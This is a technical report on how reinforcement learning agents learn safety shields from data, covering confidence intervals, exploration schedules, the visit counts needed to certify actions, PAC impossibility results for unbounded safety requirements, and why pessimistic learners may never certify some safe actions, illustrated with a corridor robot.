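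If the intervals always contain the true probability in their interior, each shield's decision is stable but may be wrong. The pessimistic shield always blocks jumping, and the optimistic shield always allows it. If the rule requires a safety probability of at least 0.95, the true shield allows jumping, so the pessimistic shield never matches it. If the rule requires more than 0.95, the true shield blocks jumping, so the optimistic shield never matches it.

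A learned shield can become exact in the limit even at gap zero, if the choice between an optimistic and a pessimistic shield suits the rule. Under the "at least" rule, an optimistic shield whose intervals stay valid and shrink to zero eventually blocks every pair that is too risky and never blocks one exactly at the risk limit. Until then, however, it allows pairs that are too risky. A pessimistic shield avoids this, but it may wrongly block pairs exactly at the risk limit.

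Such ties are rare. A model has finitely many pairs, so for a given horizon only finitely many limits produce a gap of zero, and a limit drawn at random from a continuous range would almost surely not be one of them. Near-ties are a bigger problem in practice. If the risk of jumping were 5.1%, the gap would be 0.001, and every estimate would have to be correspondingly precise.

### Does random exploration reach every pair?

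All this assumes that the agent visits every pair infinitely often. When the graph is known, only pairs with more than one possible next state need these visits, because the others have nothing to estimate. In the corridor, only crossing and jumping need them. The agent usually visits the uncertain pairs by taking random actions at a fixed rate ε, like the 5% of steps that bypass the shield in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, where every episode begins in the same state.

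Take a pair whose state is d steps away from the starting state. At each of those d steps, the agent takes the right action with a probability of at least ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and the environment then moves to the right next state with a probability of at least p_min, the lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Once there, the agent takes the action in question with a probability of at least ε/|A|. In every episode that lasts long enough, the agent therefore tries the pair with a probability of at least

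(ε/|A|)^(d+1) · p_min^d.

The bound holds regardless of what happened in earlier episodes and which shield is in force. So over infinitely many episodes, the agent tries the pair infinitely often with probability one. If the gap is also positive, this is enough to prove that the learned shield converges to the true one.

This guarantee is extremely weak in practice. With ε = 0.05, four actions and ten deterministic steps, the bound is 0.0125¹¹, or about 10⁻²¹. At that rate, an agent that completed a million episodes per second would take about 27 million years on average to make one visit.

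The bound assumes that the agent's policy does not help it try the state-action pair. If the agent's usual route passes through the state, a random action tries the pair in about one visit out of 80. Pairs are harder to try when the agent can reach them only by taking several blocked or unattractive actions in a row, because each of those actions multiplies the probability by another 1/80. An agent whose random moves also obey a pessimistic shield has no such guarantee.

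Optimistic exploration still needs random actions. Suilen and colleagues collect data with the policy that is best under the optimistic reading of their intervals. This policy can ignore a state-action pair forever once another looks better. In a 30-state chain whose transition probabilities changed during learning, they found that they had to add random actions, so they followed the optimistic policy 80% of the time and divided the remaining 20% among the other actions.

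Constant exploration also keeps causing falls after the shield has become exact. In the corridor state C the robot has three actions, so with ε = 0.05 it takes each of them at random in one visit out of 60. Random jumps then cause a fall in one visit out of 1,200, and random crossings in one out of 6,000. Together they cause one fall per 1,000 visits.

One remedy is to let ε fall over time, but the guarantee can fail if ε falls too fast. If ε is 1/i in episode i, the probability of trying a pair one step away by random actions alone is of order 1/i². These probabilities have a finite sum, so if the agent's policy never leads it to the pair, it tries the pair only finitely often, with probability one. For a pair d steps away, the bound above still gives infinitely many tries if ε falls no faster than i^(−1/(d+1)). With d = 10, ε would still be 28% of its initial value after a million episodes.

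A separate exploration rate for each state works better. Suppose that on its nth visit to a state, the agent acts at random with probability 1/n. Resets return the agent to the starting state infinitely often. On the nth visit, it tries each action there with probability at least 1/(n|A|). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. It therefore reaches every possible next state infinitely often, and the same argument applies to those states. The share of random steps in each state falls towards zero, but the agent still takes dangerous actions infinitely often. If it has valid intervals, it can stop exploring at random once the pessimistic and optimistic shields agree.

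### Runs without resets

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the agent can always start again from the initial state. Without resets, the argument still works if the agent can get from every state to every other state, because random actions then give every state-action pair a fixed minimum chance of being tried within any sufficiently long stretch of steps.

The corridor has no such connection, because the robot cannot leave the island or the pit. Without resets, it can either cross or jump, and only once, so its model of these two pairs rests on at most one observation in total, however long it explores.

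*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies an agent that knows exactly where each action leads, but not which places are safe. Under the paper's algorithm, which was tested on a simulated rover exploring unknown terrain, the agent visits a new place only if it can reach it safely and return safely to the area it already trusts. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but also keeps it from ever exploring any place with no safe way back.

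Failures that end the run are a harder obstacle than one-way doors. If we add an action that lets the robot walk back from the island to C, it can cross repeatedly. Each crossing has a 1% chance of ending in the pit, so the run lasts 100 crossings on average. When the robot falls, its record contains exactly one fall, whatever the true risk is, and it can collect no more data. An agent cannot visit a pair infinitely often if every visit has a fixed chance of ending the only run.

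The requirement of infinitely many visits therefore fits simulators, and systems where people can repair or replace the agent after a failure. In one of the test environments of Brorholt and colleagues, an agent that falls into a hole either climbs out, with a small probability, or goes back to the start, so data collection continues. If a single machine can fail irreversibly, no exploration schedule gives convergence for the state-action pairs that can cause the failure, unless information about them comes from another source.

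### When the certified set can only grow

A shield that converges may still reverse its decisions along the way. Suppose linearly updating intervals are computed from 300 crossings with three falls. The upper end of the interval for the risk of falling is 0.042, so the pessimistic shield allows crossing. If the next 50 crossings include six falls, the interval becomes 0.025 to 0.053, and the shield blocks crossing again.

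To rule out such reversals, the intervals have to be valid at all times. An ordinary 99% confidence interval is valid for one sample size fixed in advance. Each time a learner recomputes its intervals, the chance that at least one has been wrong grows. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, contain the true value at every sample size at once. They show that this is equivalent to being valid at any random time, however it is chosen. A shield needs this property because the number of visits to a pair depends on earlier outcomes, which affect both the shield and the agent's policy.

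For outcomes that either happen or not, one of their formulas gives a half-width of

0.85 · √((ln ln(2N) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α))/N).

After 2,000 crossings and with α = 0.01, the half-width is 0.051, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary Hoeffding interval. With an observed risk of 1%, the pessimistic shield needs about 3,200 crossings instead of 1,700 before it allows crossing. The half-width still shrinks to zero, at the fastest rate that the law of the iterated logarithm permits, so the convergence argument still holds. To cover a whole model, one divides α among its uncertain transitions.

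The bounds of a valid interval can still move outwards, so the learner intersects each new interval with all earlier ones. If every interval contains the true probability, so does the intersection. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) credits this observation to Darling and Robbins (1967). Turchetta and colleagues also intersect their intervals, so that the set of places they classify as safe never shrinks. For the problem of choosing inputs to an unknown function, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) proves that the lower bounds never fall, the upper bounds never rise, and each safe set contains the previous one.

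When the intervals are intersected, each new family of models is contained in the previous one. The worst case over a smaller family cannot be worse, so the pessimistic safety probability of a pair never falls, and a certified pair stays certified. Likewise, the optimistic shield can lose pairs but never gain them. With probability at least 1 − α, the true shield lies between the pessimistic and optimistic shields throughout learning.

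Since there are finitely many pairs, the pessimistic shield can change only finitely often. It eventually stops changing even if the gap is zero or the agent stops visiting some pairs. The fact that a shield has stopped changing is therefore no evidence that it is exact, since the agent may no longer be trying the pairs that are still missing.

The fallback for hopeless states is an exception to monotone growth, because the agent may have fewer actions to choose from even though the set of certified pairs has grown. Once the data are sufficient to certify one action in such a state, the fallback switches off, and the shield blocks the other actions it used to allow.

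Intersection also makes errors permanent. If an interval excludes the true probability once, all later intersections exclude it too, and the intersection may eventually become empty, which leaves no model to compute a shield from. With valid intervals, the probability of an empty intersection is below α. With linearly updating intervals, the intersection is certain to become empty eventually for any uncertain transition that the agent keeps trying, because the narrow intervals drift entirely above the true probability at some times and entirely below it at others. Intersection is also unsuitable if the environment changes, since an old interval may exclude the new probability. Suilen and colleagues designed their intervals to recover from such changes, but if a learner can do this, its shield may later forbid actions it previously allowed.

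## How many visits make a pair known?

Infinitely many visits are enough for convergence, but a learner has to act after finitely many. Algorithms with guarantees on learning time therefore fix a count m and treat a pair as known once the agent has tried it m times. From then on, the agent trusts its estimate for that pair. The m required depends on whether the shield needs the pair's possible next states or only a limit on its risk.

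### Known pairs in R-max

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, describe an algorithm that keeps a complete model of the environment from the first step, although most of that model is invented at first. Their version also covers games against an opponent. In a Markov decision process it works like this:

1. At the start every pair is unknown. In the model, an unknown pair leads to an invented state that pays the maximum reward for ever.
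2. The agent computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model and follows it.
3. It records where each pair leads. When a pair reaches the required count, the observed frequencies replace the invented transition.
4. The agent computes a new plan and continues.

The invented reward attracts the agent to unknown pairs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that over any T steps, either the agent's expected average reward is within α of the best achievable, or the agent tries an unknown pair with probability at least α/R, where R is the maximum reward. Each pair stays unknown for at most m visits, so the agent eventually runs out of unknown pairs to try and must then earn nearly the best average reward.

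Their count is much higher than necessary. With N states and an accepted error of ε in the average reward, it is at least (4NTR/ε)³. For the corridor's four states, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,600³, or about 4.1 billion visits to each pair. Much of the excess comes from a loose step in the proof. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly gives the accuracy they need after fewer than three million visits.

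*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses intervals from the first visit on and plans with the most favourable model inside them. It also calls a pair known after m visits and ignores later data about it. This cutoff is needed for the proof, because every update changes the policy and the proof allows only a limited number of changes. In the paper's experiments, a very large or unlimited m worked better.

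### A shield reverses the default

R-max treats an unknown pair as leading to the best possible state, whereas a pessimistic shield treats it as leading to the worst. If the graph is known, the worst case is limited to the next states that the graph lists, so the shield treats crossing as risky, but never the walk from B to C. If the graph is unknown, any untried pair might lead to the pit.

When R-max overrates an unknown pair, the agent tries it and collects data that corrects the error. But an agent that obeys a pessimistic shield avoids unknown pairs that the shield underrates, so those errors remain. R-max's guarantee that the agent either does well or learns something therefore has no counterpart for the shielded agent.

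If the threshold m is too small, the shield may allow a dangerous action, whereas if it is too large, the agent only loses reward while it waits. The threshold therefore has to limit the chance of certifying a pair wrongly, even if this means certifying some safe pairs late.

### Visits needed to learn a support

Suppose the graph is unknown, but every nonzero transition probability is at least p_min. If a pair can lead to some next state, each visit misses that state with probability at most 1 − p_min, and n visits all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To bring this down to δ, the agent needs

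n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p_min)).

With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 visits. The count grows roughly in proportion to 1/p_min, and with p_min = 0.001 it is 2,995.

Finding all of a pair's possible next states takes more visits. With p_min = 0.01 there can be up to 100 of them, and dividing δ among them raises the count to 757. The qualitative shield doesn't need the complete list, because the backward computation blocks a pair as soon as it has one transition to a state removed earlier. For each pair that the true shield blocks, the set of states removed earlier is fixed, and the pair leads into it with probability at least p_min. One observed transition into that set is enough, so 299 visits per pair still suffice. Unseen transitions can only make the learned shield too permissive, so it should keep blocking each pair until the pair reaches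 that count.

Testing a pair in this way is harmless only if the pair is safe. If each crossing has a 1% chance of ending in the pit, the probability of at least one fall in 299 crossings is about 95%. The first fall shows that the pair is unsafe, and the qualitative shield then blocks it permanently. Learning the shield by trial therefore causes about one accident for each pair that can lead directly to an unsafe state.

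### Visits needed to bound a risk

A shield with a 5% limit needs less information about crossing, because the data only have to show that the probability of a fall is at most 0.05, not whether a fall is possible at all. Suppose the robot can repeat the crossing, with a reset after each attempt, and the true risk of a fall is 0.01.

At 95% confidence, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the risk at which so few falls would have a probability of only 2.5%. After n crossings without a fall, the upper end r solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.025. It is at most 0.05 once

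n ≥ ln(40) / (−ln 0.95) = 3.689/0.0513 = 71.9,

so after 72 crossings. Only the upper end matters to a shield, so one could also put the whole 5% error on that side, which reduces the count to 59.

Even a crossing that deserves certification often fails this test. With a true risk of 1%, the chance of 72 crossings without a fall is 0.99⁷², or 0.485. A longer test can tolerate some falls and passes more often:

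| Falls tolerated | Crossings needed | Chance of passing if the true risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 48.5% |
| 1 | 110 | 70% |
| 2 | 142 | 83% |
| 3 | 173 | 90% |

The robot has to choose a row in advance. An action with a risk of exactly 5% has a chance of just under 2.5% of passing each test. If the robot may move on to the next row whenever the action fails, these chances can add up to as much as 9.8%.

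Hoeffding's inequality needs far more data. Its half-width is √(ln(2/δ)/2n), so if the observed risk is 0.01, the interval stays below 0.05 once the half-width is at most 0.04. With δ = 0.05 this takes

n ≥ ln(40) / (2 · 0.04²) = 1,152.8,

or 1,153 crossings. During that many crossings the robot falls about 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.7 times in 72 crossings.

The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every true probability, including one half, where random variation is largest. Rare events vary much less, and the Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for this. The difference matters more as the limit gets stricter, because the Clopper–Pearson count grows with the inverse of the limit and the Hoeffding count grows with the square of that inverse. For a 1% limit and no falls at all, Clopper–Pearson needs 368 visits and Hoeffding needs 18,445.

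Anyone who left out the square root, as the formula printed by Brorholt and colleagues does, would certify crossing after only 37 attempts without a fall. An action with a 5% risk passes this test about 15% of the time, six times as often as it passes the exact test.

These counts assume that only one probability about the pair is unknown, as when every next state is either perfectly safe or already lost. If the values of the next states are themselves uncertain, the shield needs the whole distribution. Strehl and Littman use a bound that covers every set of next states at once. For a pair with k possible next states, it keeps the total-variation error below η after

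n ≥ ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) / (2η²)

visits. For k = 2 this is Hoeffding's count again. For k = 10, η = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, it is 3,102.

### Many pairs at once

A 5% chance of error per pair is too high for a model with many pairs. With 1,000 uncertain pairs, about 50 intervals could be wrong. The usual remedy is to allow each of K pairs an error probability of only δ/K. The probability of at least one error is then at most δ, because it can't exceed the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the errors depend on one another. This is called the union bound.

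The price is small, because δ appears only inside a logarithm:

| What the learner wants to establish | Visits, one pair | Visits per pair, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No missed next state of probability 0.01 or more | 299 | 986 |
| Risk at most 5%, Clopper–Pearson, no falls | 72 | 207 |
| Risk at most 5%, Hoeffding, observed risk 1% | 1,153 | 3,312 |

Multiplying the number of pairs by a thousand roughly triples the visits each pair needs. However, a crossing with a true risk of 1% has only a 12% chance of going 207 attempts without a fall, so the zero-fall test is rarely practical in a large model. Brorholt and colleagues divide δ among individual transitions, which requires slightly more visits.

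These counts apply when the learner checks the data only once. Strehl and Littman let it check after every visit by extending the union bound to all m intervals for each pair. The count m then appears on both sides of the inequality. With Hoeffding's bound, m is about 3,700 visits for one pair, instead of 1,153, and about 6,000 for 1,000 pairs.

Strehl and Littman conclude that their bounds still hold when the agent's choices depend on past outcomes, as when it avoids a pair after a bad one. One way to see why is to imagine that the environment fixed a long list of outcomes for each pair before the start, and that every visit reveals the next item. The agent's choices affect how many items it sees, but not what the first m items are.

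### Why no count works for every environment

Without p_min, no number of visits rules out an unseen transition, and over an unlimited horizon even a very rare transition can determine whether the robot is safe.

Suppose a robot stands on a platform and can only stay there. In the model this is a self-loop, a transition from a state back to itself. If the robot instead falls with probability q at each step, it is still safe after h steps with probability (1 − q)ʰ. When q is one in a million, it survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999, but ten million steps with a probability of only about 0.00005. The probability of staying safe for ever is 1 if q is zero, but 0 if q is positive, however small.

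*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses this jump to prove that no probably approximately correct (PAC) learning algorithm exists for safety requirements. A PAC algorithm proposes a policy at every step, and with a chosen confidence, at most N of these policies fall short of the best one by more than ε. N may depend on the size of the environment, on ε and on the confidence, but not on the transition probabilities.

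The proof uses two platforms, which this report calls A and B. The robot starts on A and can stay there or move to B, where it must remain. In one world only B leaks, and in another only A leaks. In both worlds, the probability of a leak is q per step.

1. No policy is good in both worlds. If only B leaks, a policy within ε of the best must stay on A for ever with probability at least 1 − ε. If only A leaks, the same policy ends in a fall with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε below one half, that is far from the best policy, which moves to B at once and never falls.
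2. Suppose a PAC algorithm existed, with a bound N that holds with 90% confidence. Consider its first 2N + 1 steps, and choose q so small that in either world no leak shows up during these steps with a probability of at least 90%. For N = 1,000,000, a leak of one in 20 million is small enough.
3. In each world there is then a probability of at least 80% that no leak shows up and that at most N of the 2N + 1 policies are bad.
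4. As long as no leak shows up, both worlds look exactly like a third one in which neither platform leaks. In that third world, the algorithm would therefore have to produce a run of policies that are mostly good for the first world with probability at least 80%, and a run that is mostly good for the second with probability at least 80%.
5. Both cannot be true of the same run, because at least one of the 2N + 1 policies would then be good in both worlds. Two events that exclude each other cannot each have a probability of 80%.

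The argument also applies to the qualitative shield when the graph is unknown. If only one of A and B leaks, the true shield restricts the robot to the other. If a learned shield matched the true shield at all but N steps, whatever the transition probabilities, a policy that obeyed it would be the PAC algorithm that the theorem rules out.

Convergence in the limit is still possible. If the agent tries every pair infinitely often, then with probability one it eventually sees every possible next state, and the learned supports are exact from then on. Without p_min, however, the learner cannot tell whether this has happened, and it can take arbitrarily long.

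*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that PAC learning is possible for exactly those formulas of linear temporal logic that a fixed number of steps can decide. These include "safe for the next 100 steps" but not "safe for ever". The result holds even for learners with a simulator that can sample any pair at will, so this limit does not come from the difficulty of reaching pairs.

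They also give a lower bound on the number of samples. In their example two actions look identical until a transition of probability p occurs, and a learner that fails with probability at most δ needs at least

ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is 230. The formula has the same form as the support count, which gives 299. The factor of 2 appears because a learner without any evidence can still guess, and guesses right half the time. The support count is therefore not wasteful: in this example no method could reduce it by more than about a quarter. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

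### Ways round the result

One solution is a finite horizon, which Brorholt and colleagues use for their shields. On the platform, a 5% limit over h steps allows a leak of about 0.05/h per step. If there are no falls, Clopper–Pearson certifies that bound after 72 visits for one step, 7,192 for 100 steps and 71,918 for 1,000 steps. The number of visits grows in proportion to the horizon but stays finite and doesn't depend on p_min.

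Discounting weakens the requirement more smoothly. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives a run a score of 1 if it stays safe and 1 − λⁿ if it first becomes unsafe at step n, where λ is slightly below 1. The paper shows that PAC learning is then possible without knowing the probabilities. With λ = 0.99, a platform without a leak scores 1 and a platform with a leak of one in 10,000 scores about 0.99 on average, so the jump disappears. But a robot that falls after 500 steps still scores 0.993, which may be acceptable for a preference about timing but poorly represents a requirement that the robot never fall.

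Knowing the graph is enough to determine the qualitative shield, because the graph shows which platform leaks. It is not enough for a shield that limits risk over an unlimited horizon. Suppose the robot leaves a waiting room through an exit with probability 0.000003 per step and through a trapdoor with probability 0.000001. Its risk of ever falling is 25%. If the two probabilities were swapped, the graph would be the same but the risk would be 75%. On average, only one step in 250,000 gives any information about which case is true, and with smaller probabilities such steps would be even rarer. Alur and colleagues mention one PAC algorithm for known graphs, by Fu and Topcu. Consistent with this example, its guarantee depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, according to Yang and colleagues.

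If p_min is known, a finite number of visits is enough. Suppose every nonzero probability is at least 0.01. The platform's leak is then either zero or at least 1% per step, and seeing no fall in 299 visits rules out the leak with 95% confidence. Without p_min, the same 299 visits would only show that the leak is below about 1.2% per step, which doesn't limit the risk of a fall over an unlimited horizon.

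Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) build a practical algorithm on this assumption in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. To estimate the highest probability of ever reaching a set of target states, the algorithm simulates runs, counts the transitions of each pair, and computes a lower and an upper bound from the resulting intervals. Sets of states that the agent can stay in forever need special treatment, because the upper bound there can remain too high no matter how often the algorithm updates it. To recognise such a set, the algorithm needs a bound like p_min to establish that the pairs it has tried there cannot lead out of it.

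In a second setting, Ashok and colleagues assume that the learner also knows how many possible next states each pair has. Once the learner has seen that many different next states for a pair, it has the complete support and doesn't need to wait for more visits. Crossing has two possible next states, so one success and one fall would be enough.

An earlier method based on p_min had the same kind of guarantee, but even for a system with 12 states, it needed simulations longer than the age of the universe to update a single value. On realistic test problems, the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues often gave reasonably precise bounds within minutes. It can also stop at any time and report its current bounds, although Yang and colleagues point out that these may be too wide to exclude anything.

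Ashok and colleagues consider p_min a fairly light assumption. For chemical reactions, people usually know bounds on the rates, and for a system described in a modelling language, they can read the smallest probability off the description. For a robot on an unfamiliar floor, the source of the number is much less clear, and a wrong value invalidates the guarantee. If the designers assume 0.01 but the platform leaks with probability 0.001, then 299 visits pass without a fall 74% of the time. The shield would then certify the platform with a stated error of 5%, and a robot that stayed there would eventually fall with certainty.

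## Which safe actions does a pessimistic learner never certify?

A visit count helps only if the agent can make the visits. Suppose an agent never leaves its pessimistic shield, not even for an occasional random move, and learns about a state-action pair only by trying it. Under qualitative safety, this agent's shield never grows, however much data it collects. Under probabilistic safety with a known graph, the shield can grow in some cases. But if the agent starts without data and always has a certified action, it keeps the shield it would have under a risk limit of zero.

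### Why the qualitative shield never grows

When the graph is unknown, the learner can keep, for each state-action pair, a list of the next states it has not ruled out. At first, the list for an unfamiliar pair contains every state. The learner runs the backward computation on these lists as if they were the true supports. The result is the pessimistic shield, the largest set of pairs that is closed and safe according to the lists.

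Let X be the shield before a batch of data and Y the shield after it. The agent took only pairs in X, so only the lists of those pairs can have become shorter. The proof that X and Y are equal has two halves:

1. X is still closed and safe according to the new lists, because a shorter list contains no new next states. Y is the largest such set, so it contains X.
2. Y was already closed and safe according to the old lists. If a pair is in X, every next state on its old list is safe and has an action in X, and therefore in Y. If a pair is in Y but not in X, its list has not changed, so every next state on it is safe and has an action in Y. X was the largest closed and safe set under the old lists, so it contains Y.

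The same argument applies to every later batch, so the last shield equals the first, however many times the learner visits the certified pairs. The explorable set, meaning the pairs a learner can eventually certify while taking only certified actions, is therefore the initial shield.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove closely related results for deterministic systems. Their uncertain model assigns each pair a set of possible next states, like the lists above, and their feasible zone is a closed and safe set of pairs. They show that a zone can grow under a given model exactly when one can add a set of outside pairs that start in safe states and whose possible next states all have an action in the zone or in the added set. (The added set must not be empty, which the printed theorem leaves out but the proof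 requires.)

As a corollary, if a zone is the largest one under the old model and can grow under a new one, the new model must rule out some next state of a state-action pair outside the zone. An agent that stays inside the zone and learns only about the pairs it tries can never rule out such a state, so the zone never grows.

Yang, Zheng and Li describe the end point of safe exploration as an equilibrium between a feasible zone and a model. The zone is the largest one that is feasible under the model, and the model is the least uncertain one that exploring the zone can produce. They call this zone the explorable maximum feasible zone and note that it may be smaller than the maximum feasible zone under the true dynamics. Their algorithm enlarges its zone by assuming that similar state-action pairs have similar outcomes. Without this assumption, the zone would not grow beyond the initial one.

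Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, prove that repeating an action with a known outcome never enlarges the safe set, even if the learner may draw conclusions about similar actions, because in a deterministic environment the first try of an action in a state reveals everything about its outcome there. They also show that, under their definition of safety, any learner can certify at most the states from which some sequence of actions leads back to the initial safe set. The learner normally cannot compute this bound, because it depends on the unknown transitions, so an agent whose shield has stopped growing cannot work out how much it is missing.

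Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent that holds a probability distribution over possible dynamics. Many methods treat the uncertainty about different pairs as independent to simplify computation. Moldovan and Abbeel allow correlations, which they consider usually necessary for safe exploration because the agent has to learn about a pair before visiting it.

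### A robot that never leaves its base

Suppose the robot in the corridor knows that the pit is unsafe and that staying in B leads to B, but knows nothing about any other pair. The list for stay in B is then {B}, and every other list is {B, C, I, P}. The backward computation removes P and then every pair with P on its list, which leaves only stay in B. The robot stays at its base forever, although walking to C and back is safe.

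Knowing a lower bound p_min on the nonzero probabilities doesn't help. The learner can use it to compute how many visits settle a pair's support, but the robot never tries walk. Telling the robot that walking leads to C isn't enough either. This rules out the pit as a next state of an outside pair, as the corollary requires, but the robot still has no certified action in C. To certify walk, it would also have to know that back leads to B.

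If the robot did not know the outcome of staying, it would have no certified action. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give their agent an initial safe set and the transitions needed to move around in it. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) also start from a given set of safe state-action pairs, and note that otherwise nothing could guarantee that the first step is safe.

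### With a known graph and a risk limit

Knowing the graph lets the robot walk to C and back, because the qualitative shield is available before the first step. Under a 5% risk limit, repeated visits improve some probability estimates, but for an agent without initial data, these are not the estimates the shield needs in order to allow more actions.

Before any data arrive, the interval for each transition of an uncertain pair runs from nearly 0 to 1, so the worst model leads to the pair's worst next state almost every time. Brorholt and colleagues never let the lower end of an interval fall below 10⁻⁸, so crossing initially has a worst-case safety probability of 10⁻⁸. In general, the worst-case safety probability is 1 if the agent can avoid unsafe states whichever of the graph's transitions occur, and almost 0 otherwise. The first shield with a 5% limit is therefore the qualitative shield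 computed over the same horizon.

The agent then tries only pairs from this shield. All their next states already have a value of 1, and any weighted average of ones is 1, so better estimates of the weights change nothing. In every state with a value near 0, all actions remain untried. Their intervals stay as wide as before, so the state's value stays near 0 and each new shield is the same as the last.

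A risk limit of 5% therefore gives this agent no more freedom than a limit of zero. It never certifies any of the additional pairs that the true shield allows because their risk is small. (Pessimism about the agent's own behaviour can have a similar effect. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, where the model was exact, the shield that assumed the most dangerous behaviour on paths not taken permitted the same actions as the qualitative shield.)

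| Pair | True shield with a 5% limit | Learner that knows the graph | Learner that knows only stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, stay | allows | certified from the start | certified from the start |
| B, walk | allows | certified from the start | never certified |
| C, back | allows | certified from the start | never certified |
| C, cross | allows | never certified | never certified |
| C, jump | depends on how the rule treats a tie | never certified | never certified |
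| I, stay | allows | certified, but the robot never gets there | never certified |

Losing one pair can also make the learner lose the pairs that lead to it. If the robot could not go back from C, it could only cross or jump there. The true value of C would be 0.99, so over two or more steps the true shield would allow both walk and cross. The pessimistic learner would give C a value near 0 because the robot has never crossed. It would then block walk as well, and the robot would stay at its base despite knowing the graph.

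### When better estimates certify an untried pair

The shield can grow if the agent gets data about a risky pair before that pair is certified. The fallback of Brorholt and colleagues is one way to get such data. When a state has no certified actions, it lets the agent take those that look nearly as safe as the best one.

Suppose every run starts on a ledge above the base. The robot's only action there is to climb down, which ends at the base with probability 0.99 and in the pit with probability 0.01. At the base, it can also climb back up, which always leads to the ledge. At first the worst-case value of the ledge is near 0, so the shield blocks climbing up. But the robot still starts each run on the ledge, where the fallback lets it climb down. After 72 descents without a fall, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk is below 5%. The worst-case value of the ledge is then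 at least 0.95, so the shield certifies climbing up, even though the robot has never tried it.

Data collected before the first run can have the same effect. Suppose earlier records show that an action ends in the pit at most 3% of the time and otherwise leads to a state with a worst-case value of 0.96. The action's worst-case value is then 0.97 · 0.96, or about 0.931, so the shield blocks it. If the agent can reach the later state another way and more visits raise that state's worst-case value to 0.985, the action's value rises to about 0.955 and the shield certifies it.

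Neither route helps certify a pair that has no data of its own and a rare bad outcome. If climbing up could also end in the pit, even once in a million attempts, the worst model would give that outcome a probability close to 1, however much data the learner had about the ledge. With a known graph, the shield certifies an untried pair only if every next state the graph lists has a worst-case value of at least 0.95, ignoring the tiny lower bounds of the intervals.

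Under this rule, an obedient learner never certifies a safe pair without data if at least one of its listed next states remains below the threshold. That next state may be unsafe, like the pit, or it may only look unsafe because the agent has never tried the actions there. A pair with data can also stay blocked if the agent can no longer visit it or if its risk is exactly at the limit.

When Brorholt and colleagues made random moves obey the shield too, their agents eventually stopped exploring new actions.

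### Random trials within a risk budget

Whether the learner permanently loses the action *cross* depends on the kind of shield. A threshold shield checks each state-action pair separately, so it rejects even a small chance of trying an action with an unknown risk. The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues checks the whole randomized choice and requires the worst-case expected budget at the next step not to exceed the current budget.

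Suppose the robot in C has never crossed and has a budget of 5%. It proposes to cross with probability x and to go back otherwise. In the worst model, crossing always ends in the pit, where the required budget is 1. Going back needs no budget, so the worst-case expected budget is x, and the shield accepts any x up to 0.05. Therefore the robot can cross in one run out of 20, and even if every crossing were fatal, the risk per run would be at most 5%.

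At this rate, 72 crossings take 1,440 runs on average, provided that someone resets the robot after a fall. If none of them ends in a fall, the estimated worst-case risk of crossing is below 5%, and the robot may then cross once in every run. Since the true risk of a crossing is 1%, the risk per run during the trials is only 0.05%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't need this kind of exploration, because they sample every pair in a simulator before the agent starts. Such exploration is impossible with a budget of zero, so it doesn't avoid the no-growth result for qualitative safety.

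Moldovan and Abbeel give another reason not to judge each pair in isolation. In one of their examples, two policies use the same pair, but one can get home with a probability of at least 0.8, while the other is certain to end in a state it can never leave. Labelling the pair as safe or unsafe would either allow both policies or block both.

### What the learner loses

Crossing is a rare-risk pair, meaning that it can cause harm, but with a probability below the limit. Collecting data about it involves real harm, since on average one crossing in 100 ends in the pit. Heck and colleagues point out that the qualitative shield may block most actions in environments where almost every action carries some small risk.

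When stay is the robot's only known action, the support of walk is unknown. Trying walk would have been safe, but the learner cannot tell this before the first attempt, because its list for walking to C is the same as its list for an action that leads straight into the pit.

Entire safe regions may be reachable only through such pairs. The robot could stay safely on the island forever, but it can only get there by crossing or jumping. Yang, Zheng and Li note that the largest feasible zone may consist of several separate regions, and that exploration starting in one will probably remain there. They suggest restarting exploration in the other regions. This would work for the robot that knows the graph if someone carried it to the island, where staying is already certified. The robot that knows only about staying in B would have no certified action there.

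Some learners never certify certain safe actions because they also require that the agent always be able to return. Suppose C also has a risk-free one-way bridge to the island. The qualitative shield allows the bridge, because the robot can stay safely on the other side. Roderick and colleagues would exclude it, since they count a pair as safe only if the agent can return to the initial set safely and with certainty. Turchetta and colleagues build the same requirement into the largest set that any algorithm could classify as safe.

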